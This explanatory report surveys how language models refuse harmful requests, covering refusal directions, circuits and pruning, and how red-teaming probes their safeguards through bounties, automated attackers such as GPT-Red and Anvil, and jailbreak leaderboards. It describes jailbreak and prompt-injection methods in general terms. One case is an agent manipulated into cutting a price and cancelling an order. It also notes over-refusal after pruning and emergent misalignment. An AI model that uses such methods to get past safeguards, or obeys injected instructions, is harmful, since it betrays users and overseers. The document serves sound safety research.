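In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of comparing averages. They found regions, which they call concept cones, where every direction controls refusal. A two-dimensional cone with edges b₁ and b₂ contains every mixture λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ in which neither λ is negative and at least one is positive. All the models they tested had cones of up to five dimensions, although some directions in the larger cones worked poorly.

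The directions in a cone could still belong to one mechanism even if they are perpendicular, because removing one sometimes weakened another in later layers. The researchers therefore looked for directions that stayed equally strong when the others were removed, and found several. In a small Gemma model, removing four or more of these together disabled refusal more effectively than removing the direction found by Arditi and colleagues' method. This is better evidence of separate mechanisms, though the search used the same target answers for every direction and may have missed other directions.

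Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to safety. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of tasks the model cannot do and of questions with missing information. The cosine similarity between these directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was typically between 0.4 and 0.6, so they were related but clearly distinct.

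Yet adding any of these directions had nearly the same effect. The model refused more harmful requests and more harmless ones, and the trade-off between the two barely depended on which direction was added. The choice of direction mostly changed the style of the refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for more detail. Removing the safety direction was more selective, eliminating most safety refusals but leaving refusal rates of roughly 30% to 50% on several other kinds of request. A plausible reading is that several processes lead to refusal and share a final stage, which would explain why one direction can control so much without being the whole mechanism.

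### Which weights carry refusal?

The lasting effects of training are in the weights. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment*, Boyi Wei and colleagues (2024) looked for weights that matter to safety but not to ordinary tasks. They set chosen weights to zero, which is called pruning, and used a related method to remove simple components of a weight matrix, called ranks. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026) reports that the safety-critical regions made up about 3% of the weights and 2.5% of the ranks. If refusal depends on so little of the network, a small change to the weights could disable it.

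Zong and colleagues tried the reverse, adding refusal by copying weights from a safety-trained model into a matching model without the safety training. They used two pairs of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each layer of these models has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. In the larger of their tests, they chose 100 harmful prompts that one safety-trained model refused and its counterpart answered. Copying all the MLP weights produced 61 refusals, while copying all the attention weights produced 8. Together these cover at most 69 of the 100 prompts, so some refusals must need both parts.

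The MLP weights in layers 8 to 11 were the most useful group of four layers, and the researchers' step-by-step search picked that group first for both pairs of models on all three sets of harmful prompts. However, copying this group alone produced only 13 refusals out of 100, and the next-best group produced 11. Copying six of the seven groups produced 64, slightly more than copying all seven. Refusal is therefore only weakly localised, and the parts interact. Copying the MLP weights also caused over-refusal. The hybrid with all the MLP weights refused 33 of 100 harmless prompts, compared with 2 for the attention hybrid.

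### What pretraining leaves behind

Some of the components that produce refusals exist before safety training begins. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave harmful requests to three pretrained models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, which refused 48%, 35% and 16% of them, respectively. In each model, the researchers found a circuit, a sparse set of connected components with less than 1% of the MLP neurons, that still produced refusals when they switched off the rest of those neurons. When they removed the circuit, the models stopped refusing requests in that test, and they answered 88–91% of another set of harmful requests, up from 33–48%.

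The isolated circuits refused every harmful request in the first test, but a circuit that refused all requests would have done the same, so this result does not show that they could tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Separate searches of the same model also found circuits that shared only 26% of their components on average, so finding a small part of the model that can control refusal does not mean finding everything that controls it.

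When Yu and colleagues put the Llama model through safety training, its refusal circuit gradually changed. The overlap between the circuits at successive checkpoints fell from 98% to 78% after 20 checkpoints. They suspected that these changes spilled over into weights needed for other tasks. When they restricted training to the weights of one circuit, the models gave fewer harmful answers and over-refused less than with ordinary safety training, and they largely kept their other abilities. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports that a pattern linking safety refusals to refusals for lack of knowledge was already present in base models, and that fine-tuning left it largely intact.

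Pretraining also affects which jailbreaks work later. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) pretrained three models on each of 25 datasets, varying the initial weights and the order of the data. They then made two post-trained versions of each model, which differed only in the order of the post-training examples. This produced 150 models of about a billion parameters each. For each model, they measured how often it failed to refuse each of some 3,200 jailbreak prompts.

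Pairs of models from the same pretraining run failed on nearly the same prompts, with an average correlation of 0.984. The correlation was 0.811 for pairs from separate runs on the same data and 0.779 for pairs from runs on different data. The most effective of 91 attack templates against one model remained the most effective 67% of the time after post-training was repeated, but 27% of the time after a new pretraining run. Safety training evidently builds on the pretrained network and keeps some of its peculiarities. Every model in the main comparison had the same kind of safety training, so the experiment does not show that the choice of safety training matters little.

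In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared three training methods. They trained copies of three base models by plain imitation, by imitation of answers with written safety reasoning, or by preference optimisation, the family of methods that includes DPO. In all three models, training with reasoning produced a refusal direction unlike those from the other two methods. In the Llama and Qwen models, that direction also grew stronger gradually across the layers, while the directions from the other two methods peaked in the middle layers.

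The three training methods also affected behaviour differently. On one set of attacks, the success rate against the Gemma model fell from 72% before training to 31% with imitation, 8% with reasoning and zero with preference optimisation. The model refused 36% of harmless prompts after imitation, 1% after reasoning and 32% after preference optimisation. Preference optimisation used a different selection of prompts, so the training method may not account for the whole difference.

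### Finding the weights behind harmful answers

All these experiments look for the parts of a model that produce refusals. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked instead for the weights a model needs to write a harmful answer once it stops refusing. They disabled refusals in a copy of each model, collected the copy's answers to 412 harmful requests, and estimated how much each weight in the original model contributed to those answers.

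The estimate uses the model's loss, L, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the harmful answer. A lower loss means a more likely answer. For a weight W, the importance score is

I(W) = W × ∂L/∂W

The second factor is the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as W increases. Setting W to zero changes the loss by about −I(W). Suppose W is 0.5 and the gradient is −0.2. The score is then −0.1, and removing the weight raises the loss by about 0.1, which makes the harmful answer less likely. A weight with a negative score therefore supports harmful answers. The researchers averaged the scores over all the examples and considered pruning only the weights with negative averages.

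Many of those weights also help with ordinary writing. To avoid pruning them, the researchers also computed scores for harmless instructions and answers. They ignored the sign of these scores, because a weight with a large effect in either direction could matter. They then took any weight that ranked high on the harmless list off the harmful list, and pruned those that remained. If the harmful list were A, B, C and D, and the harmless list were B, D and E, they would prune A and C.

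The main experiments used Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (14 and 32 billion) chatbots. The researchers pruned about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in an 8-billion-parameter model. Most of the test requests came from a different dataset and covered adult content, hate speech, malware, physical harm and privacy violations. An automated grader scored each answer from 0, for a refusal or a harmless reply, to 1, for full and specific help.

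| Attack | Llama 8B, before → after pruning | Qwen 14B | Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated request with a role-play instruction | 0.238 → 0.001 | 0.150 → 0.001 | 0.337 → 0.002 |
| 256 examples of compliance before the request | 0.425 → 0.239 | 0.286 → 0.021 | 0.240 → 0.013 |
| Further training on harmless data | 0.300 → 0.036 | 0.204 → 0.083 | 0.224 → 0.153 |

Pruning random weights of similar size had almost no effect, so the choice of weights mattered. The method did not isolate every ability, however. When the researchers used it to target factual knowledge, harmful answers declined along with factual accuracy.

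To test whether pruning simply made the models refuse more, the researchers disabled refusal and prefilled the start of a harmful answer. The pruned models then often produced repetitive or incoherent text instead of usable help. Their average scores under this combined attack were 0.35 for Llama, 0.13 for the smaller Qwen and 0.46 for the larger one. Llama's score had been about 0.67 before pruning, so a good deal of harmful ability remained. The reductions were larger on held-back requests from the dataset that had supplied the pruning examples, where the best settings cut harmfulness by 82% to 95% while lowering trivia test scores by no more than five percentage points.

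The researchers chose weights using only one category of harm, such as malware, after removing examples that overlapped with the category they would test. Pruning those weights also substantially reduced hate speech, instructions for physical harm and other harmful answers. The models seem to use some of the same weights for all these kinds of harm, although the topics have little in common.

Those weights appear to be specific to helping with harmful requests. Orgad and colleagues also studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad advice makes it malicious on unrelated subjects. Pruning the weights behind harmful answers only occasionally reduced this misalignment, while pruning a separately chosen set reduced it much more. Misuse and a model's own harmful behaviour may therefore need different remedies.

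Of the models' general abilities, pruning harmed instruction following most, partly because it made the models more cautious. Llama's refusal rate on harmless questions about personal finance rose from 2% to 70%. The Qwen models still answered most of these questions, but often apologised first. Developers train models to refuse harmful financial requests, so this side effect suggests that the pruned weights are closely related to what the models learned during safety training.

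### How safety training makes harmful answers separable

How well pruning worked depended on the model's stage of training. Orgad and colleagues measured how much they could reduce harmful answers before a model lost more than five percentage points on the trivia test. With a prefilled opening, pruning reduced harmful answers by 48% in the pretrained Llama model and by 92% in the chatbot made from it.

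The researchers followed the change in more detail in OLMo 3, an open-weight model family with published checkpoints. The reduction was 37% after basic pretraining, 82% after supervised fine-tuning and 98% after DPO. When they also disabled refusal and allowed a loss of ten points, the reduction was only 39% after supervised fine-tuning, but 94% after DPO and 96% after the final reinforcement learning.

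Safety training appears to produce refusal first and a deeper change later. After supervised fine-tuning, pruning worked mainly by strengthening refusal. After DPO, pruning could impair a model's ability to write harmful content even when the model no longer refused. A Mistral chatbot trained to follow instructions but without explicit safety training showed little of the deeper separation, with a reduction of 40% under the same conditions.

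The comparison cannot show that DPO itself was the cause, because each checkpoint has also had more training than the one before. Pruning cut the pretrained Qwen models' harmful answers by more than 90%, but these models already refused 40% to 48% of harmful requests, and the researchers suspect that their pretraining included alignment data. The method could not separate harmful answers from general ability in a Qwen chatbot with 1.5 billion parameters, and separated them best in the two largest.

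### Recognising harm, refusing and writing a harmful answer

A model may represent a request as harmful and still answer it. Zhao and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *Minionese* (2026), found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and could change each independently. They also found that some jailbreaks suppressed refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) likewise reports that safety-related features in the middle layers stayed substantially active after an attack succeeded.

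Attacks do not all work this way. *HARC* (2026) compares three. A role-play attack suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact, while an attack that disguised the request as code suppressed both. An attack in which another language model rewrote the request reversed the harmfulness signal but activated the refusal signal. The single-direction account does not easily explain this last result, since the model complied even though its refusal signal was active. For the role-play and rewriting attacks, both signals were strong again once the model was writing its answer, but this was too late to stop it from complying.

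Orgad and colleagues tested whether these abilities also depend on different weights. After pruning the weights used to generate harmful answers, they asked the models to judge whether requests were harmful and to explain why. They prefilled the start of each reply for every measure below except the refusal rate, because the pruned models otherwise refused nearly every request for an explanation.

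| Measure | Llama 8B, before → after pruning | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers (0 to 1) | 0.55 → 0.04 | 0.17 → 0.00 |
| Refusal of harmful requests | 85% → 99% | 100% → 100% |
| Harmful requests correctly identified | 99% → 100% | 99% → 90% |
| Harmless requests wrongly called harmful | 2% → 32% | 0% → 8% |
| Quality of explanations of harm (1 to 5) | 4.6 → 4.2 | 5.0 → 3.9 |

The models could still recognise and explain harm after losing most of their ability to produce it. The separation was imperfect, since Llama called many more harmless requests harmful and Qwen's explanations became worse. Recognition and refusal were harder to separate. When the researchers used the more drastic of two methods to remove Qwen's refusals, it correctly identified only 18% of harmful requests, down from 99%. Its explanations were also confused. For example, it said a request about software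 piracy was harmful because "pirate software" is an ambiguous phrase. The researchers could not remove Llama's ability to detect harm without also damaging its general abilities.

Refusal and harmful writing also differed in where their weights lay. Pruning refusal weights in five to seven consecutive layers had about the same effect as pruning them throughout the model. For harmful writing, no range shorter than half the model was enough, and in the Qwen models even half was too little. Refusal therefore looks like a gate, at least in the sense that one can disable it in a single place. This is compatible with Zong and colleagues' result that copying four layers restores few refusals. If refusal needs many layers working together, damaging a few can disable it, but copying a few isn't enough to restore it.

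Both sides of the argument over internal control can use these findings. Supporters can point to the weights behind harmful writing as a possible target. A model that recognises and explains harm but cannot produce it would also be useful for moderating content. Defenders of ordinary post-training can cite the OLMo results, which suggest that training on outputs alone can change more than whether a model refuses. But that change did not protect the models by itself. Before pruning, the DPO-trained OLMo model still scored 0.64 for harmfulness once the researchers disabled its refusals and prefilled its answers.

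Pruning did not erase what the models knew, either. Fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples brought back much of the pruned models' harmful writing, though some answers had the form of harmful instructions without the useful detail. Pruning therefore differs from unlearning, which tries to remove the knowledge itself. Orgad and colleagues regard pruning as a way to study models and not yet as a defence developers could deploy.

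## How does red-teaming find gaps, and what can it not show?

Studies of weights and activations help explain why refusals fail, but they reveal little about how often a deployed chatbot will help someone dangerous. Developers estimate that mostly by attacking the chatbot themselves or paying others to do it.

A red-teaming campaign begins with a choice of harms to test for and a threat model, which describes what the attacker wants, what they can access, and how much time and skill they have. Testers then write or generate attacks, and people or other models judge the replies. The developer grades the failures by severity, repairs the safeguards and attacks them again.

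Choices made early in a red-teaming exercise limit what its result can show. In 2026 Anthropic ran bug bounties, which pay outsiders for the flaws they find, on its safeguards against biological weapons. Participants tried to get answers to eight set questions past the company's classifiers, separate models that block dangerous prompts and replies. This tests what a determined chat user can extract on those subjects, but not what one could extract on other subjects or what an attacker could do with stolen weights.

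### Experts, crowds and bounties

Experts in a subject know which answers would be dangerous. Anthropic has worked with Thorn, a charity, on child safety and with the Institute for Strategic Dialogue on election integrity. OpenAI has used outside testers since the 2022 launch of its image generator DALL-E 2, according to *OpenAI’s Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025). Government testers sometimes get deeper access. Anthropic gave American and British government teams prototypes of its safeguards and versions of its models that ranged from unprotected to fully protected. It found that this access helped the teams discover more sophisticated flaws.

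Crowds supply many more attempts. Anthropic's 2022 exercise collected tens of thousands of attacks, and a later public challenge offered prizes for getting through eight levels of questions. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 participants had more than 300,000 chats with the model. Four teams passed every level and shared $55,000. One of them used a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most or all of the harmful requests in a test. The best attacker's result matters much more than the average one, because this jailbreak revealed a general flaw in the safeguard even though almost everyone failed.

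Good attackers are getting harder to recruit. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, describes an online arena where people compete to break models. The top performer in its original version was a lawyer from Melbourne, but many tests now involve agents that browse the web and use software, and setting up an attack on one takes more technical skill. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are both able and willing to do the work.

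### Training a model to attack

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez and colleagues (2022) used one language model to write test questions for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. A classifier identified tens of thousands of offensive replies. The researchers also trained a question-writing model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the chatbot replied offensively. Its questions drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but they became repetitive. This kind of reward encourages a model to keep exploiting a weakness it has found rather than look for another.

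OpenAI noted that automated red-teamers often either repeated known strategies or produced novel attacks that did not work. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) sought both variety and success by splitting the task in two. Automated methods first produced a varied list of goals, and reinforcement learning then trained an attacker to achieve them. A separate reward for each goal keeps the attacker from settling on a single easy target.

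OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a much larger effort. OpenAI used self-play, training an attacking model and a varied group of defending models at the same time. Training rewarded the attacker for causing failures and the defenders for resisting attacks while still completing their original tasks, so the defenders could not do well by refusing everything. Once they had learned to resist an attack, the attacker had to find a new one. OpenAI then compared GPT-Red with human red-teamers in scenarios unlike those used to train it. GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of them, compared with 13% for the humans.

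Those attacks were prompt injections in which a third party hides instructions in a web page, file or email that an AI agent will read, so the user is the victim, not the attacker. The result shows how strong trained attackers have become, but it is only indirect evidence about whether a model will help a user who wants to do harm.

### Anthropic's system against its bounty hunters

In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an automated attacker that would find jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all its bounty participants combined. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records that the company met this goal on October 6.

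The comparison used the biological weapons bounties that ran between April 20 and September 11. It set the system's findings against the best human submission for each of the eight questions on each of three generations of classifiers, giving 24 pairings. The system did better in 23 and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

In November Anthropic published more about the system, which it calls Anvil. According to 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anvil runs many Claude sessions in parallel, and each revises its attack based on the replies. In one of the bounties, people had spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a highly severe jailbreak for one of the eight questions and weaker ones for three others.

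Anthropic designed this test, ran it and graded the results. Anvil also has tools for probing the classifiers' scores, which an outside attacker would not normally see. If it used them here, some of its advantage came from better access rather than skill. But a margin of 23 to 0 is hard to explain by grading alone, and a developer looking for flaws has good reason to use its extra access.

People still found attack strategies that Anvil missed. Anthropic had Claude sort samples of human and Anvil attacks into 54 strategies. Of these, 30 appeared in both samples, 18 only in the human sample, and 6 only in Anvil's. The strategies unique to Anvil were more effective, with a median score of 0.65, compared with 0.38 for those unique to the humans.

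These counts allow a rough estimate of how many strategies both sides missed, using a method that ecologists apply to animal populations. The humans used 48 strategies, and Anvil used 30 of them, or 62.5%. If Anvil found the same share of all strategies, its total of 36 implies that about 58 exist, so both sides missed about four. But the method assumes that the two searches were independent, and Claude learned much of what it knows from human writing. Strategies that are hard for people to think of are probably hard for Claude too, so both sides likely missed more than four.

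### Judging the answers

An attack has succeeded only if the reply would help someone cause harm, which can be hard to judge. A reply can sound eager and confident but be useless because its steps are wrong. Another can begin with a warning and recommend consulting a professional, then supply the one detail the attacker lacked. Software that looks for the usual wording of a refusal would misjudge both. Experts can do better, but they are slow and expensive. People also disagree about whether an attack worked, as reviewers often did in Anthropic's 2022 exercise.

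Large campaigns therefore rely on other models as judges, but when successes are rare, even an accurate judge can flag mostly harmless replies. Suppose 10 of 10,000 replies are truly harmful, and the judge catches 90% of harmful replies but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag 9 harmful replies and about 100 harmless ones, so only about 8% of the apparent successes are real. One remedy is to send every flagged reply to several judges from different companies and count only the replies that nearly all of them confirm. This removes false alarms, but it cannot recover the harmful reply the first judge missed.

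The problem gets worse when the judge's scores are also used as the reward for training an attacker. The attacker then learns to elicit whatever replies the judge scores highly, which may include replies that only look dangerous.

Cybersecurity is easier to judge because testers can check whether an attack worked in a simulated environment, though they still have to agree on what counts as a success. 智东西 describes a test in which outside experts attempted 22 combinations of task and model and reported 11 successes. Anthropic rejected nine because its rule required the protected model to carry out every step itself, and the experts had used a second, less protected model to write or run attack code. The experts' success rate was 50% by their own count and 9% by Anthropic's. Anvil met the stricter rule in all 24 combinations in the test.

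Anthropic's rule isolates the safeguards the company wanted to measure. But a criminal would have no reason to follow the rule and could well combine a strong protected model with a weaker unprotected one. The stricter count can therefore miss cases where the protected model was useful to an attacker.

### What a clean result proves

Suppose testers make 1,000 attempts and none succeeds. If each attempt has the same chance p of succeeding, independently of the others, then the chance of 1,000 failures in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

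(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

A success rate much above 0.3% would therefore very likely have produced at least one successful attack. For any large number n of tests without a successful attack, this threshold is approximately 3/n.

At a success rate of 0.3%, 1,000 attempts would produce three successes on average and have a 95% chance of producing at least one. A model that blocks all 1,000 attempts in a test could therefore still be very likely to fail at least once in the next 1,000.

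The true rate may be far below the bound. If every value of p from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely before the test, the chance of at least one success in the next 1,000 attempts is about 50%. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million attempts without a success, and a popular chatbot receives more messages than that in a day.

Red-teaming attempts are rarely independent. Testers often produce 1,000 prompts by combining a few attack templates with many harmful requests. If all the prompts from one template succeed or fail together, 1,000 prompts from ten templates amount to only ten tests. If none of the ten succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is about 26%.

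### Attackers who adapt

Even a correct bound covers only attempts like those in the test. An attacker can learn from each failure and look for the prompts that work. Someone trying the 10,000 combinations of a lock with four ten-digit dials in random order will need about 5,000 tries on average, but at most 40 if each dial clicks at the right digit. A reply slightly less guarded than the last one can give an attacker the same sort of clue. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) found that adaptive attacks broke most of the published defences it tested, including many that had seemed strong against fixed attacks.

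A change of attacker can also make an earlier result useless. Anthropic's safeguards are meant to stop users from extracting the hidden reasoning that its models produce before they answer. 智东西 reports that human experts made about 102,200 requests before they obtained a substantial leak. Anvil obtained its first after 435. Had the human experts stopped at 100,000 requests without a substantial leak, the formula would have given a success rate below 0.003% per request, or at most about a 1.3% chance of success in 435 requests.

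An attacker with a good enough copy of a system can also make most of their failed attempts where the developer can't see them. GPT-Red developed an attack on a simulation of an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, then used the attack on the real agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and to cancel another customer's order.

Attackers also improve over time. Anvil usually succeeded more often when it ran on a more capable Claude model, so a safeguard that resists today's version may not resist the next. Developers therefore have an advantage while only they can use their best models. When Anthropic left the attacking model's own safeguards on, those safeguards blocked 97% of the red-teaming sessions, but an attacker with a capable open-weight model would not have that obstacle.

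### Repairing what the testers find

Red-teaming makes a system safer only if someone fixes the flaws it uncovers. Developers usually do this through adversarial training on the successful attacks, and they can also use those attacks to train their classifiers.

The repairs can be very effective against known attacks. An early version of GPT-Red discovered prompt injections that imitate a model's own chain of thought. OpenAI reports that these succeeded up to 95% of the time or more against GPT-5.1, but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, which had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. Only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections overall still worked against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also tested the model for over-refusal and lost abilities and found neither, so its robustness did not come simply from doing less.

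The 0.05% figure measures GPT-5.6's resistance to GPT-Red, whose attacks it had been trained on. The test used new environments, but GPT-Red had finished its own training before it generated those attacks, so it had no chance to learn the new model's weaknesses. OpenAI says it kept finding new threats to existing models as it scaled up self-play. Resistance to injections also did not guarantee resistance to misuse. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that by August 2026 someone had found a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

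Anthropic's work on leaks of hidden reasoning shows how much the apparent size of a repair depends on the test. The company updated its classifiers and measured the effect in three ways, with these results:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks that the classifier missed | 31.5% | 0.4% |
| Requests Anvil needed for half its sessions to succeed, Opus 5.5 | 2,631 | 9,003 |
| The same, Fable 5.1 | 1,254 | 3,764 |
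| Extraction success rate in real traffic, Opus 5 | 18.6% | 8.1% |
| The same, Fable 5.1 | 33.8% | 0% |

The repair removed nearly 99% of the problem when tested against fixed attacks, but Anvil, which could adapt, needed only about three times as many requests as before. The 99% figure mostly shows that the classifier had learned the old attacks. The results from real traffic are encouraging, although Anthropic made other improvements during the same period and does not credit the whole decline to this work.

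Adversarial training is worth doing, and a method that alters a model's internals is only worth using if it works better than adversarial training. Adversarial training generalises much more reliably to new examples of a known attack than to new kinds of attack. It can also generalise too far, as when Claude v1.3 refused even harmless requests for role play.

### Reporting and grading flaws

Many flaws are found only after release, by outsiders. In ordinary software security, a researcher reports a flaw privately, the company has a few months to fix it, and the researcher can then publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that jailbreaks have no comparable system. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers, so both have direct experience of the problem and an interest in how developers solve it.

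OpenAI and Anthropic run bounties for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers must apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement and accept a grade based on criteria they cannot see. Under Anthropic's agreement, they may not disclose even jailbreaks that the company has already fixed, unless it consents. A jailbreak often works on several companies' models, but it is unclear whether a participant may warn the other companies.

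Other developers offer less. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI evidence of a universal jailbreak, including redacted replies about building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated response. Anthropic also excludes jailbreaks from its general bug bounty, but it gives an email address for reporting them.

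Publishing a working jailbreak before the developer fixes it could help someone use it, so there is a real reason for secrecy. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept secrecy for full prompts and harmful replies. They want researchers to be free to describe their findings in general terms after a fix or a fixed delay, and to tell governments and other affected companies sooner. They also propose an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them and coordinate repairs. It would be modelled on CERT/CC, a centre that has done this for software since 1988.

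Google objects that such programmes are a poor fit because fixing these problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Anthropic's results partly support both sides, because its fix stopped nearly all the known attacks but only slowed an attacker who could adapt. Prompt reporting is still valuable, since most people who misuse a published jailbreak will copy it rather than improve on it.

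After the US government reportedly suspended access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch, Anthropic opened a less restrictive channel for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks of the model. Anyone can submit a report without signing an agreement, share it with other companies, and publish it once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic does not pay for these reports, and the channel does not cover weapons.

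Developers also grade the reports themselves, and a company that advertises its safeguards has a motive to call a flaw minor. Companies may also disagree widely about how serious the same flaw is. Anthropic published an early draft of a shared severity scale developed with partners in Project Glasswing, a cybersecurity collaboration. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own scale. The Forum's scale grades a jailbreak on how much capability an attacker gains, how widely the jailbreak works and how easy it is to use. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, likens this scale to CVSS, the standard system for scoring software flaws.

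A jailbreak can rate high on one of these qualities and low on another. One that works on every subject but yields only what a search engine would find has wide scope but adds little capability. Another might work on only one virology question and take an expert a week, yet supply the step that a weapons programme lacked. The first would rank as worse by attack success rate. A common scale makes such judgements easier to compare between companies, but the conflict of interest remains if each company still rates itself.

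### Security theatre or evidence?

Feffer and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, compared published exercises and found little agreement on what red-teaming is for, who should do it, what resources testers need or what they should report. They warned that offering red-teaming as an answer to every risk comes close to security theatre, which reassures people without making them much safer. A company can truthfully announce that experts attacked its model for weeks without revealing how hard they tried, what they found or whether anyone fixed the flaws.

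A safety case would make such a claim easier to check. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and engineers have long written them for things like nuclear plants. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), including researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, wrote one for a hypothetical developer in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. The developer uses red-teaming to estimate how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards, then puts that estimate into a model of how many people would make the effort and how much harm they could do.

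Suppose 1,000 people a year would like a chatbot's help with an attack. Of these, 300 would keep trying for an hour and 3 would keep trying for 100 hours, and one in a hundred of those who got help would cause serious harm. The expected number of serious attacks is 3 a year if getting past the safeguards takes an hour, and 0.03 if it takes 100 hours. Safeguards that are far from perfect can therefore still prevent most of the harm. But if one of the three successful people posts the jailbreak online, all 1,000 can use it at once, and the expected number rises to 10 a year until the developer fixes it. An argument that the safeguards are adequate should therefore cover how quickly the developer detects and fixes jailbreaks, as well as how strong the safeguards are.

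Red-teaming is much more useful for estimating the risk of misuse than for showing that a model is safe. It measures the effort an attack takes, such as the number of hours or requests an attacker needed. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, turning on the safeguards increased the number of messages Anvil needed by up to 28 times. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) also compares models by what it costs to break them. The other inputs to a risk estimate, such as how many people would persist and how many could turn advice into a weapon, have to come from elsewhere and are mostly guesses.

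Estimates of the effort needed to get past safeguards can also go out of date quickly. In 2025 Anthropic used human red-teaming, its bug bounty and tests of how fast it could respond to new jailbreaks as evidence that its safeguards against weapons misuse were sufficient. It also committed to keep checking the safeguards because their effectiveness could change. A year later, its own system was finding more serious jailbreaks in two days than bounty hunters had found in weeks or months. A safety case that estimated effort from the 2026 bounties alone would have overstated how long the safeguards could withstand the strongest attacker then available.

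## How well do the safeguards of deployed models hold up?

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* points out that developers usually compare a new model's safeguards with its predecessor's. This shows whether a company has improved, but not whether its product is harder to misuse than a competitor's. According to GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, there is no agreed way to judge such safeguards or compare them across models. Several outside groups now publish comparisons anyway, and one of the most detailed comes from FAR.AI, Adam Gleave's non-profit.

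### Fifteen hundred attacks on four models

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested the flagship models of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI in June and July 2026. They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 can carry a harmful request on their own, for example by placing it inside a fictional document. The rest support the request, disguise it, or press the model further after its first reply.

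These techniques combine into more than 100 million possible attacks. The researchers drew 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer assembled another 500, favouring techniques that tend to work. All the attacks were static, so none changed in response to a model's replies.

The team used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half stated a harmful purpose. The others asked for technical details that have little legitimate use, without saying why. To save money, the researchers tried each attack on 8 requests per domain, then 24, then all 72, and dropped any attack that succeeded on fewer than half the requests at either of the first two stages. They called an attack a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of a domain's 72 requests.

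Automated graders counted an attack as successful only if the reply complied, addressed the attacker's actual goal and contained at least half of the harmful points on a checklist. The checklist matters because models trained on safe completions can sound cooperative while leaving out everything dangerous.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
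|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The table counts an attack if it was universal in at least one domain. By that measure, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 6% of the random ones. The expert's attacks did best in the same domains as the random ones, so the expert mostly exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently. The researchers also tested the previous Anthropic and OpenAI models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and found no universal jailbreaks for them either. Random search found more universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 than for its predecessor, Grok 4.3.

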